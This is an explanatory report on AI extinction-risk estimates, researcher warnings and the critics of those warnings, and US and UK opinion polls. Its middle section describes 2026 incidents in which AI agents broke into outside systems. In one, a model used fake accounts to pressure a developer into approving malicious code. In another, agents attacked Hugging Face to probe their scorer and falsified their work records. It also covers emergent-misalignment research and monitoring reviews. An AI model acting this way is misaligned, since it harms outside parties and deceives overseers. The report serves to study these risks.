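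Irving was one of several current and former employees who took part in a video project by Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, estimated in his video that the chance of AI leading to human extinction is 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high". Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, an alignment engineer at OpenAI, said the laboratories were racing each other "kind of blindfolded" and that nobody knew whether the result would be a cure for cancer, the loss of every job or the death of everyone.

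### Ten per cent of what?

In these warnings, speakers repeatedly give a probability of 10%, but for different events. The table adds several well-known estimates that Axios collected in September.

| Who | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Above 10% |
| Nanda, September 2026 | AI leads to human extinction | Not given | At least 10% |
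| Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | One year | 4% |
| Christiano, September 2026 | The same | Three years | 15% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | One year | About 10% |
| Hinton, August 2026 | "Doom" | Not given | 10% to 20% |
| Amodei | A catastrophic outcome | Not given | 10% to 25% |
| Elon Musk | "Doom" | Not given | About 20% |
| Roman Yampolskiy | "Doom" | Not given | 99.99% |

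Fortune (2026) called Hubinger's figure close to ESPAI's 2022 median of 10% for the question about losing control of AI. The gap is wider than it looks, because ESPAI's respondents had no time limit and could count permanent disempowerment as well as death, while Hubinger meant the death of everybody within ten years. If a 10% risk per decade continued for a century, the total would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. That isn't Hubinger's forecast, since he may well expect the danger to peak soon and then fall. But he is clearly much more worried than the typical ESPAI respondent. The survey's 2023 median for the next hundred years was 5%.

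Christiano's September figures put 11 percentage points of risk in the second and third years, more than five a year, so he already expected the danger to grow. Ten weeks later he had more than doubled his estimate for the coming year. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that he cited the hundreds of mathematical results OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. He now saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slowed, and wanted companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect those algorithms from theft. He admitted that few people shared this view. By "AI takeover" he may mean something slightly different from the loss of control he wrote about in September, when he warned that his numbers were subjective and not based on a precise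 model.

Hinton has given a wider range of figures than anyone else in the table. Bensinger and colleagues quote him as calling a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years "a reasonable number", and as saying in April 2024 that he actually thought the existential risk was more than 50%. He has said that his lower figures allow for the views of colleagues who are less worried. He told CNN in August 2026 that anyone who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". His estimates are therefore good evidence that he takes the danger very seriously, but hardly any evidence that the right number is 15% rather than 5% or 50%.

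Bengio has signed four of the five statements. He also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, whose 2026 edition, according to Axios, concluded that today's systems couldn't cause humanity to lose control. That conclusion is compatible with the statements he signed, which concern future systems. Hubinger also distinguished between current and future systems.

### The people who wrote "Concrete Problems"

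Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, notes that Christiano co-wrote an influential paper on AI safety with Amodei in 2016. The paper was "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", and three of Christiano's co-authors, Amodei, Chris Olah and John Schulman, signed *Pacing the Frontier* ten years later.

Christiano's other technical work is just as practical. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) credits him with inventing reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards answers they would rate highly. Companies use it to make chatbots more helpful. In his November interview with Patel, Christiano said that repairing faulty rewards and building better graders would help with the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping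 a superintelligence under control.

He treats the small fault and the catastrophe as parts of the same problem, and he works on the version that researchers can test. Anyone sorting researchers by the subjects of their papers in 2016 would have put him among those concerned with misbehaving office robots. Not everyone who studies faulty rewards fears extinction, though. Many study them because such faults make products worse, and a paper's title doesn't show which concern led to it.

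### The dissenters

LeCun, who has left Meta and founded a company called AMI Labs, gave the bluntest reply. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he also calls Amodei "deluded". *'I think he's completely deluded'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he blames that summer's incidents, in which AI agents broke into outside systems, on leaky sandboxes, the closed environments where companies test their models. This fits his 2019 argument that machines have no wish to dominate unless somebody builds it in, and that competent engineers can contain them. A leak explains how the agents got out but not why they went through it, which a worried researcher would ask first.

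LeCun's position on probability is a little softer than "zero concerns" suggests. Axios quotes him as saying that any estimate of doom is a wild guess, but that it is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Many people take nuclear war very seriously, so one could accept that comparison and still want precautions. He and Hinton agree that the numbers are guesses but disagree about whether they are worth acting on.

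Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the cybersecurity company SentinelOne, told the Associated Press that the arguments themselves "don't really hold water" and appeal to a childish style of thinking (ABC News, *A look at AI doomsday scenarios*, 2026). He sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, so he is unlikely to be ignorant of the industry.

Sceptics can object that the warnings seldom explain how everyone would die. Coxon conceded this, writing that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios". Defenders often answer that a beginner who plays a chess champion can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will do it. That comparison works if AI will outclass people as thoroughly, which sceptics doubt. A real conflict with humanity would also involve laboratories, factories and armies, which nobody can overcome by thought alone.

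Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy institute, examined specific scenarios in 2025. According to ABC News, they judged that AI could not currently cause the use of nuclear weapons because command systems have strict safeguards, though this could change if governments made AI part of the decision or if AI gained unauthorised access. They thought AI might transform the design of pathogens, but in their scenario people still directed and carried out the attack. The Associated Press reports that many AI researchers see the danger in people or nations using AI to wipe out their enemies, and it explains that misalignment would not develop from malicious intent. The disagreement here is over whether the danger is malicious use or loss of control, and neither side argues that AI itself would be evil.

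Andrew Lensen, who teaches AI at Victoria University of Wellington, complained of two polarised views, that AI will make us extinct and that it is all hype. *Should we put the brakes on AI?* (Tribe, 2026) quotes his advice to be "a bit sceptical" of the companies' motives. But Lensen also said he would love to see a global agreement to slow AI down, though he doubted that governments could reach one, and he wanted New Zealand to set up an institute to deal with both existing and existential harms. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Pentagon rejected the warning that AI researchers had backed.

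### Do the warnings serve the companies?

Critics call the warnings self-serving for several reasons. Fear may work as advertising, because a product that might end the world must be very powerful. Guerrero-Saade thinks the fear helps the companies recruit a certain kind of person. Lensen says the companies may also hope to keep out new competitors, which strict rules might do if only large firms could afford to follow them.

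The people who issued these warnings deny that their warnings are marketing. Coxon wrote that his fears were no "marketing stunt", and the employees in Palisade's videos said their concern was sincere. Their conduct is better evidence than these denials, which marketers would presumably also make. Coxon left the industry while his former employer was preparing to sell shares to the public. Hubinger announced that his company had no plan for its most important safety problem, which would be an unusual marketing message. Hinton gave up his job at Google before he began his warnings, and Russell was making his case in 2014, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

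The charge is more plausible against the executives. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public in September, and both released new models in the month when their leaders called for a slowdown. On the other side, The Jerusalem Post reported that OpenAI said it had held back a more powerful model. It also reported that Anthropic planned to warn investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list dangers in disclosures to investors partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of what anyone believes. Amodei and Altman may sincerely believe what they say and also see a commercial advantage in it.

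Interests can distort reassurance too. LeCun runs an AI company, which a public afraid of AI might regulate. People at universities and nonprofits may depend on grants for studying a danger, or have built a reputation on warning of it or dismissing it. Discarding every opinion from someone with a stake would leave few informed ones. Coxon may also be sincere but wrong about superintelligence, and an executive who exaggerates for profit may turn out to be right.

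### What a signature can show

At least 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, including some of the field's most accomplished researchers, were willing to sign a public statement that the world may need a way to slow AI down. The worry is therefore not limited to outsiders. The signatures don't establish what share of researchers agree, because nobody has published how many people saw the statement and declined to sign. The signatories would be about 13% of eligible employees if the companies had 10,000 of them, and about 3% if they had 40,000.

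People who didn't sign may have disagreed, but they may also have been on holiday, disliked one phrase or worried about their careers. When a chief executive signs and the company endorses the text, an employee who also signs risks little and may even please the boss. The same signature would be stronger evidence of conviction at a company whose leaders opposed the statement. Signatures are also less independent than survey answers, since people often sign after seeing that colleagues they respect have done so.

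The reasons behind a signature are harder still to recover. The website of *Pacing the Frontier* listed 76 personal comments when it had 1,171 signatories, so about 94% of them had given no reason beyond the shared text. The comments that exist differ widely:

- Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and thought survival depended on coordination.
- Micah Carroll, who also works at OpenAI, worried about both misuse and misalignment as new models arrive every couple of weeks.
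- Laura Weidinger of Google compared AI to electricity and wanted society to be deliberate about how it introduces the technology.
- Edward Hughes of the company Inherent wanted time to understand how society changes when many people use AI together.
- John Schulman, now at Thinking Machines, hoped the statement would make it common knowledge that companies may need to coordinate.

Gao seems to fear for everyone's life, while Hughes's comment could come from someone who expects no catastrophe, yet each counts once in the total. A signature also remains if the signer's opinion later changes. LeCun's name is still on the 2015 letter, which doesn't contradict his "zero concerns" about extinction, because he endorsed only research to make AI robust and beneficial.

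The companies could learn much more than any open letter shows by anonymously polling everyone who works on their models about the probability of catastrophe and its most likely cause. The poll would include people who declined to sign as well as those who signed, and would distinguish people who share Gao's views from those who share Hughes's.

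## What researchers conclude from harmful behaviour in AI systems

In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into the computers of outside companies, and researchers have since tried to work out why. They look at when a system does harm, because they can't observe its motive directly. A system that wants harm for its own sake should do it even when it gains nothing. A system with a wrong goal should do harm only when that helps it reach the goal, or when the goal leaves out something people care about. The behaviour closest to harm for its own sake appeared in a laboratory experiment more than a year before the break-ins.

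### Emergent misalignment

In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training the finished model further on a narrow set of about 6,000 examples. In each example, a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied code with a security hole without mentioning it. The team then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. Some of its answers praised harming people, and some said that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues named the effect "emergent misalignment" because none of the examples had contained anything like these answers.

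The fine-tuned model gave such answers about 20% of the time on eight questions the team selected, and about 6% of the time on a wider set. The original GPT-4o gave none on the eight selected questions.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, describes two comparisons showing that extra training on code is not enough to cause this effect. Models fine-tuned on secure code didn't change in this way, and neither did models fine-tuned on insecure code that the examples presented as educational. The second comparison is more informative because that code was insecure too, but the users had asked for it. Users in the original examples received insecure code without knowing it. It therefore seems that something about how the assistant treats people spread to other conversations.

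Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI offered an explanation a few months later in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). A language model learns from text by and about all sorts of people, including villains, and can continue a text in any of their voices. Later training teaches it to answer as a helpful assistant. Wang's team compared the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, before and after fine-tuning. One pattern that grew stronger was also especially active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so the team called it a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern in a normal model produced harmful answers, and weakening it in a fine-tuned model made them rarer. Further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored normal behaviour.

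On this account, the insecure code made the model more likely to continue a conversation as a malicious character would. "Evil" then names a pattern in text and activations, which researchers recognise by the kind of passage that triggers it. The pattern doesn't show whether the model wants anything. An actor and a real murderer could say the same words, so we can't tell from the words alone whether the speaker wants anyone dead.

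*Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead attributes the change to narrow fine-tuning eroding the model's existing safety training. The two accounts may be compatible, since weakening the model's helpful character could be much the same change as strengthening a malicious one.

Either account somewhat weakens Zador and LeCun's claim that machines will have no drive to dominate unless somebody builds it in. A model can apparently also pick up a villain's manner from human writing, and its developers can bring it out by accident. If such a model controlled other software, it might do harm that served no task, whether or not it had any wish to. Betley's experiment doesn't show how likely that is, because its main results concern what a model writes in reply to questions.

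### The break-ins of 2026

Most of the 2026 incidents happened during tests of hacking skill. The testers hid a piece of data, called a flag, and asked a model to break into a simulated network and retrieve it. In four cases that Anthropic assessed in September, the models were told they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately allowed internet access. OpenAI's agents were doing similar exercises, some of them impossible to solve, when they attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

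The table sorts the incidents by the four sources of harm: ill will in the machine, malicious use by people, a system competently pursuing the wrong goal, and simple failure. The companies and investigators don't use these categories, so the last column is open to argument.

| System | What it did | Apparent motive | Closest source of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed | Finishing the exercise | Wrong goal |
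| Internal Anthropic research model | Broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped | Finishing the exercise, on a mistaken view of where it was | Between wrong goal and simple failure |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company and deleted records | Finishing the exercise, on a mistaken view of what it covered | Simple failure, with recklessness |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it couldn't abort its task | Unclear | Unclear |
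| Claude Mythos 5, in the UK test | Pressured a real developer to approve malicious code | Probably finishing the exercise | Wrong goal |
| About 700 OpenAI agents | Attacked Hugging Face | Learning how they would be scored | Wrong goal |

Anthropic took some time to decide whether its models had pursued a wrong goal or simply failed. Its first report, on 30 July, called the three incidents it then knew of closer to operational failures, since the models had apparently taken their targets for part of the simulation. The company also wrote to the US Congress that the misconfiguration was to blame, "rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and later walked the letter back. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that includes the letter. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei agreed the company could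 have handled it better. By September Anthropic had concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

To test whether Mythos 5 had attacked only because it thought its targets were fake, Anthropic reran it from chosen points in the incident with clearer signs that they were real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm, but its actions hardly changed. Other copies of the model, shown each piece of output without what came before it, were also much more likely than the original had been to read it as coming from a real system. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on. It also found recklessness, a willingness to keep trying to solve a task even when this could lead to harm.

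Neither fault is malevolence. Mythos 5 stopped when Anthropic gave it unambiguous evidence that the internet was real. A system aiming to harm people would have had more reason to continue. Mythos 5 behaved more like the software in Russell's argument, pursuing the flag as its objective and giving too little weight to the security of outsiders.

Opus 4.7's behaviour was closer to an ordinary mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. It went ahead much less often when there were hints that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model stopped as soon as it realised its target was real, but this may have been luck, because it kept attacking in most reruns.

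Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these four cases, but that finding doesn't cover the UK test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model used fake accounts to pressure the developer. That is hard to describe as a slip, but deceiving someone to get a task done isn't the same as wanting to hurt them.

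The evidence of motive is richest for OpenAI's agents, because about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although the company had meant to keep them apart. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a colleague from Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), concludes that the agents seem to have carried out the attack mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answer keys. Agents with impossible tasks could pass only by cheating. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify cheats, so they also looked for ways to falsify that record. The investigators found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

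These agents were protecting their score, like the cleaning robot with its shutter, so their cover-up did not imply the guilty conscience it might suggest in a person. Other details fit the comparison with the robot less well. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gain information for the rest, which would be surprising if each simply maximised its own score. At least one refused to take part and described another agent's actions as malicious.

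The investigators had six days at OpenAI and left much of the reading to AI agents they call "often-unreliable". Their main finding about motive rests on a lot of material, but more specific claims about the goals of individual agents they investigated deserve more caution.

### Wrong goals or a "hot mess"

If a system is pursuing a wrong goal, its errors should have a consistent direction. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI models fail this way or are more often a "hot mess" whose actions further no goal. This matters for the argument for catastrophe, which assumes that a capable system chooses its actions by how well they serve its goal.

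The researchers divide a model's error into bias, which recurs when the model repeats a task, and variance, which differs from one attempt to the next. If a player's darts all land ten centimetres left of the centre, the error is pure bias. If they land all around the centre, it is mostly variance. Incoherence is the share that comes from variance:

incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

Hägele and colleagues found that failures became more incoherent the longer a model spent reasoning and acting, across all the tasks and frontier models they measured. The effect of model size varied between experiments, so they think scale alone is unlikely to eliminate incoherence. If this holds for future systems, more of the danger would come from something like industrial accidents, and less from machines that consistently pursue a goal nobody chose.

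The measure is less reassuring when a model does harm only some of the time. Suppose a run scores an error of 1 if the model does serious harm and 0 if it doesn't, and that harm occurs in a share p of runs. The average error is p, so bias² is p² and the variance is p(1 − p). These add up to p, so incoherence, the variance's share of that total, is 1 − p. In the UK test p was 9/43, or about 0.21, so Mythos 5 would count as 79% incoherent even if it pursued the flag with perfect consistency in each of those nine runs.

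The problem is clearer in Anthropic's own replication, a simulated version of a misconfigured exercise. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 about 30%. By the same arithmetic, Mythos 5 would be 20% incoherent and the newer models 70%. The newer models would score as more incoherent only because they did harm less often. Hägele and colleagues measured many kinds of task, and this objection doesn't apply to their results on ordinary errors. But a high incoherence score can't rule out a harmful plan that a model follows in one run out of five.

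Incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance, so it also doesn't measure how large the error is. If bias² falls from 4 to 1 and variance falls from 4 to 2, incoherence rises from 50% to 67%, even though total error drops from 8 to 3.

OpenAI's agents don't look much like a hot mess either. Hundreds of them worked towards the same goal for days and divided the work among themselves. One episode that became famous for being so organised doesn't disprove a pattern found across many tasks, and most long failures may well be incoherent. But a wrong goal could lead to catastrophe even if only some failures were coherent.

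### The dispute over words and test conditions

Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) write that the agents "anointed leaders" and took self-sacrificial action. They also repeat another writer's description of the groups as "civilizations". Their post, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, marks the first anniversary of Yudkowsky and So8res's book of the same name.

Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AISI had warned against such language a year earlier in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared research on AI "scheming" with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. In their view, the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too much on anecdotes and never set out a strong theory to test. A striking sentence from an agent's reasoning can mislead in the same way, because a model trained on human writing will produce human-sounding reasons whatever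 its internal process.

Critics also object that the tests are contrived. People had told the models to hack something, often with the usual safeguards switched off. Analysts quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* note that neither company's hacks would have happened without prompting, and one analyst says it is unclear whether the models are escaping on their own. McKerchar, in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, says the Hugging Face breach is more a story about containment than about an attacker. LeCun makes the same point in his remark about leaky sandboxes.

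Critics are right that these incidents tell us little about everyday use. Anthropic agrees that such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has told Claude to conduct a cyberattack, and believes that proper isolation would have prevented its four incidents. But unlike earlier laboratory scenarios, these incidents affected real companies and a real developer. Poor containment and a model's reckless behaviour can also both be to blame. One of the people who investigated OpenAI's agents called the attack "a major warning shot" in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

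An artificial test can also make a model look better than it is. The newer Claude models did less harm in the replications, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the reason. Training may have improved the models, or they may have become better at noticing when they are being evaluated. In Anthropic's tests, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. The tests don't show what the models would do if they mistook the real internet for a simulation.

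Defenders of this research reply that harm doesn't depend on malice. The 15 systems that installed the malicious package would have been no safer if the model had regretted its actions. Some of the field's most sinister terms are defined without reference to motive. For example, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) quotes Anthropic's account of "sabotage risk", which concerns autonomous actions that contribute to a later catastrophe.

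This reply is correct about damage, but a model's motives still help predict when it will cause harm. We should expect a model that hated people to harm them whenever it got the chance, and a reckless one to cause trouble mainly where a task is hard, the rules are unclear and outsiders are within reach. The incidents fit recklessness much better. "Reckless" is a human word too, but Anthropic tied it to experiments that could have come out otherwise, such as changing the evidence to see whether the model stopped, while "civilization" has no comparable test.

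### Why specialists call the present risk low

Despite this behaviour, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concludes that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. It also rates as very unlikely any severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere and that nobody has noticed. The report deals separately with misalignment that somebody deliberately engineers, and has no category for a machine that becomes hostile by itself.

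METR's staff reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) made a best guess that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

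The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic would probably not have allowed this text if it had wanted only reassurance.

In March, METR (2026) had already questioned whether Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 would catch misbehaviour, since models may notice that they are being tested. In its 2025 review, METR had also judged the risk low partly because the model in question couldn't do very much.

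This kind of reassurance weakens as models become more capable. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous goal, a 1% chance that a model with such a goal is capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and a 50% chance that safeguards then fail. The risk is 0.10 × 0.01 × 0.50, or 0.05%. If the chance of being capable enough rises to 40% for the next model and the other two probabilities stay the same, the risk is 2%. That is 40 times as great, even though the next model is no more likely to have a dangerous goal. A specialist can therefore call today's risk low and still give estimates for the coming decade like those researchers announced in September 2026.

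METR returned to the subject in November with much more access. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

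## Public opinion and the weight it gives to experts

Most people hear about the dangers of AI from the news, colleagues or films, and few will read METR's reviews or ESPAI's tables. In one week of September 2026, news outlets reported Coxon's resignation, Hubinger's estimate and the executives' calls for a slowdown. At least five polling organisations questioned Americans about AI that month.

### What Americans told pollsters

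Public First, a London polling company, began a poll for Politico five days after Coxon announced he was leaving. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about 17% of respondents called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a "significant" risk and 26% a moderate one. Ipsos ran its own poll a few days later, and Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that 73% thought AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society. The figure was also 73% in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but that question was about whether AI might threaten human survival.

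Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that 64% of respondents chose "too fast" in a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. About 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important for the US government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers.

| Poll | Dates and sample | What people were judging | Answers |
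|---|---|---|---|
| Public First (Anadolu Agency) | 13–15 September, 2,064 adults | The risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| Ipsos (Reuters) | Four days to 20 September, 1,277 adults | Whether slowing AI development would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September, US adults | Whether future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |
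| AP-NORC (Ortutay and Sanders) | 24–28 September, 2,140 adults | The speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

"Could potentially threaten" is a very weak claim. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% can agree with it and be somewhat concerned, so we can infer little from the 73% about what probability people have in mind. YouGov used a stronger verb in March. According to its *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology’s effect*, 41% were concerned that a technology *will* cause the end of the human race. The difference in wording probably explains a good deal of the gap, but not all of it, because YouGov's question didn't name AI and six months of news separate the two polls.

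The answers a poll offers matter as much. Public First offered two positions on the future of AI, and 48% chose the view that AI is "good enough" and development should pause, while 31% wanted development to continue. Quinnipiac offered four positions, including a slowdown, which 47% chose. Only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody can evaluate their safety. Many people who choose a pause when the only alternative is to continue would apparently accept a slowdown. The headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reports that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

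The public was already uneasy about the speed of AI before researchers' warnings in September. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a share of 63% in a February survey, and YouGov (2026) found 71% in early May. The AP-NORC poll found 64% in late September, about the same as Pew and lower than YouGov, although Coxon's posts had spread widely by then. Pew also recorded 16% as unsure, whereas almost everybody in the AP-NORC poll picked one of the three speeds. Among people with an opinion, therefore, 75% chose "too quickly" in February (63 out of 84) and about 65% chose "too fast" in September. The pollsters were different and their questions varied slightly, so the figures don't show that worry fell, but they give no sign that September's warnings raised it.

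Other measures also barely moved. The share of Americans who told Ipsos that AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39%, a change that chance could easily produce in samples of this size. Quinnipiac's respondents were about as likely as in March to expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives (53%). The warnings may have mostly reached people who already agreed with them, or they may have made people think more about extinction, which none of these questions measured, without changing their view of AI in general.

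### Which danger people have in mind

People can agree that a danger exists and still worry much more about others. In YouGov's March survey, 84% were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on privacy, each twice the share who feared for the human race. Gallup (2026) found that 79% expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025.

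The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the most detailed list of everyday effects. The centre asked a panel of about 1,300 adults what AI would do in 13 areas over ten years, some in February and March and the rest in June and July. People were most negative about personal privacy, with 69% expecting a negative effect and 6% a positive one. Children's safety online (61% negative) and jobs (58%) came next. Medical research was the only area where more people expected good than harm (57% against 16%). The centre didn't ask about catastrophe, so the results don't show how people would have ranked it against these effects.

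When Quinnipiac asked people which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. The balance was similar in the UCL survey, where up to 22% of researchers' answers were about people using AI to harm or deceive and up to 12% were about loss of control or catastrophe. The methods differ so much that the similarity may be partly coincidence. Still, the public doesn't seem more inclined than researchers to worry about AI itself rather than people misusing it.

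People who choose one danger over another may still worry about both. CBS News reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. This is compatible with the forced-choice result, just as ESPAI is compatible with the UCL survey, because people asked about each danger separately will report several worries, but a forced choice records only the largest.

None of these questions separates malevolence from misalignment. An "autonomous AI agent" that harms humanity might hate people, or it might be protecting its score, as OpenAI's agents did. Some respondents surely imagine an agent that hates people. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, brought up *Terminator* in an AP interview, describing it as the film "where the robots came back and killed everybody". But his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He mentioned the film to explain what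 other people relate to, and didn't claim to know where AI would end up.

### How far researchers and the public differ

Researchers are far more hopeful than the public about AI, but the two groups worry about many of the same harms. O'Donovan and colleagues reused questions that the UK's Office for National Statistics had put to the public in 2023.

| | AI researchers, 2024 | UK public, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
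| Benefits outweigh or balance the risks | 87% | 57% |
| Risks outweigh the benefits | 9% | 28% |
| AI could not have a positive effect on people's lives | Under 1% | 36% |

About 15% of the public and 4% of researchers gave neither of the first two answers. Among the rest, a third of the public and under a tenth of researchers think the risks are greater, a slightly wider gap than when everyone is counted.

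When the public and the researchers picked possible harms from a list, they had the same top three: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. Worse customer service came fourth for the public, and people spending less time with each other came fourth for researchers. The list contained harms to daily life, so this agreement doesn't extend to extinction. The researchers came from many countries and the public sample from one, but O'Donovan's team checked the researchers based in Britain and found no substantial differences on the major issues.

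American surveys show the same pattern. In the Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 56% of 1,013 experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of the public. A year later, 18% of Annenberg's panel expected a positive effect over ten years, close to Pew's figure for the public, while 39% expected a negative effect and 35% an equal mixture.

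O'Donovan and colleagues cite earlier surveys that found the same gap for nanotechnology and synthetic biology, with the public seeing higher risks and lower benefits than scientists did. People who expect little good from a technology rarely make a career of it, and those who do see its uses first-hand and earn their living from it.

Luye Bao's team, whose results O'Donovan and colleagues summarise, sorted AI scientists and members of the public by how they saw risks and benefits together, which a single scale from hope to fear would hide.

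| Group | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

Scientists are twice as likely as the public to see AI as both very promising and very dangerous. This helps explain why so many of them give extinction a 10% chance even though 87% think the benefits at least match the risks.

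Many ordinary Americans also expect both harm and benefit from AI. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% of respondents agreed that using AI in science and technology will have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% agreed that it will have valuable ones. At least 21% must have agreed with both (69.5 + 51.7 − 100), and the true share is probably higher. More people expected AI to make life better for the average person (45.4%) than worse (34.9%).

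### What researchers think of the public's fears

In ESPAI's 2023 round, Grace's team asked how far "people's concerns about future risks from AI" are due to misunderstandings of AI research. Sandkühler and colleagues report that 11% answered "almost entirely", 44% "to a large extent", 29% "somewhat", 15% "not much" and 2% "hardly at all". Together, the first two answers had been slightly more common in 2022, at 59%.

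This can be consistent with the same survey's median estimate of a 5% chance of extinction or something as bad, because a researcher can think the public's fears are exaggerated but not baseless. For example, she might think the average worried person puts the chance of extinction at 50%, while she puts it at 5%. She would then consider nine-tenths of that person's estimate mistaken. She could say that the concern is due "to a large extent" to misunderstanding and still believe there is a 5% chance of extinction.

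A researcher might think that people fear the wrong thing. A person who expects a robot to become conscious and hate its makers has misunderstood the research, even if a system with a badly chosen goal could be just as deadly. The survey question also covers every future risk, so respondents may have been thinking of panics about jobs or surveillance.

In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an "extremely bad" outcome from HLMI at least a 5% chance. The survey software assigned the question about misunderstanding at random, so the 55% result should hold for roughly the whole sample. At least 13% of researchers (58 + 55 − 100) must therefore see at least a 5% chance of such an outcome and also think that people's concerns rest largely on misunderstanding. Only about one in nine chose "almost entirely", the answer that would be hardest to reconcile with a 5% estimate.

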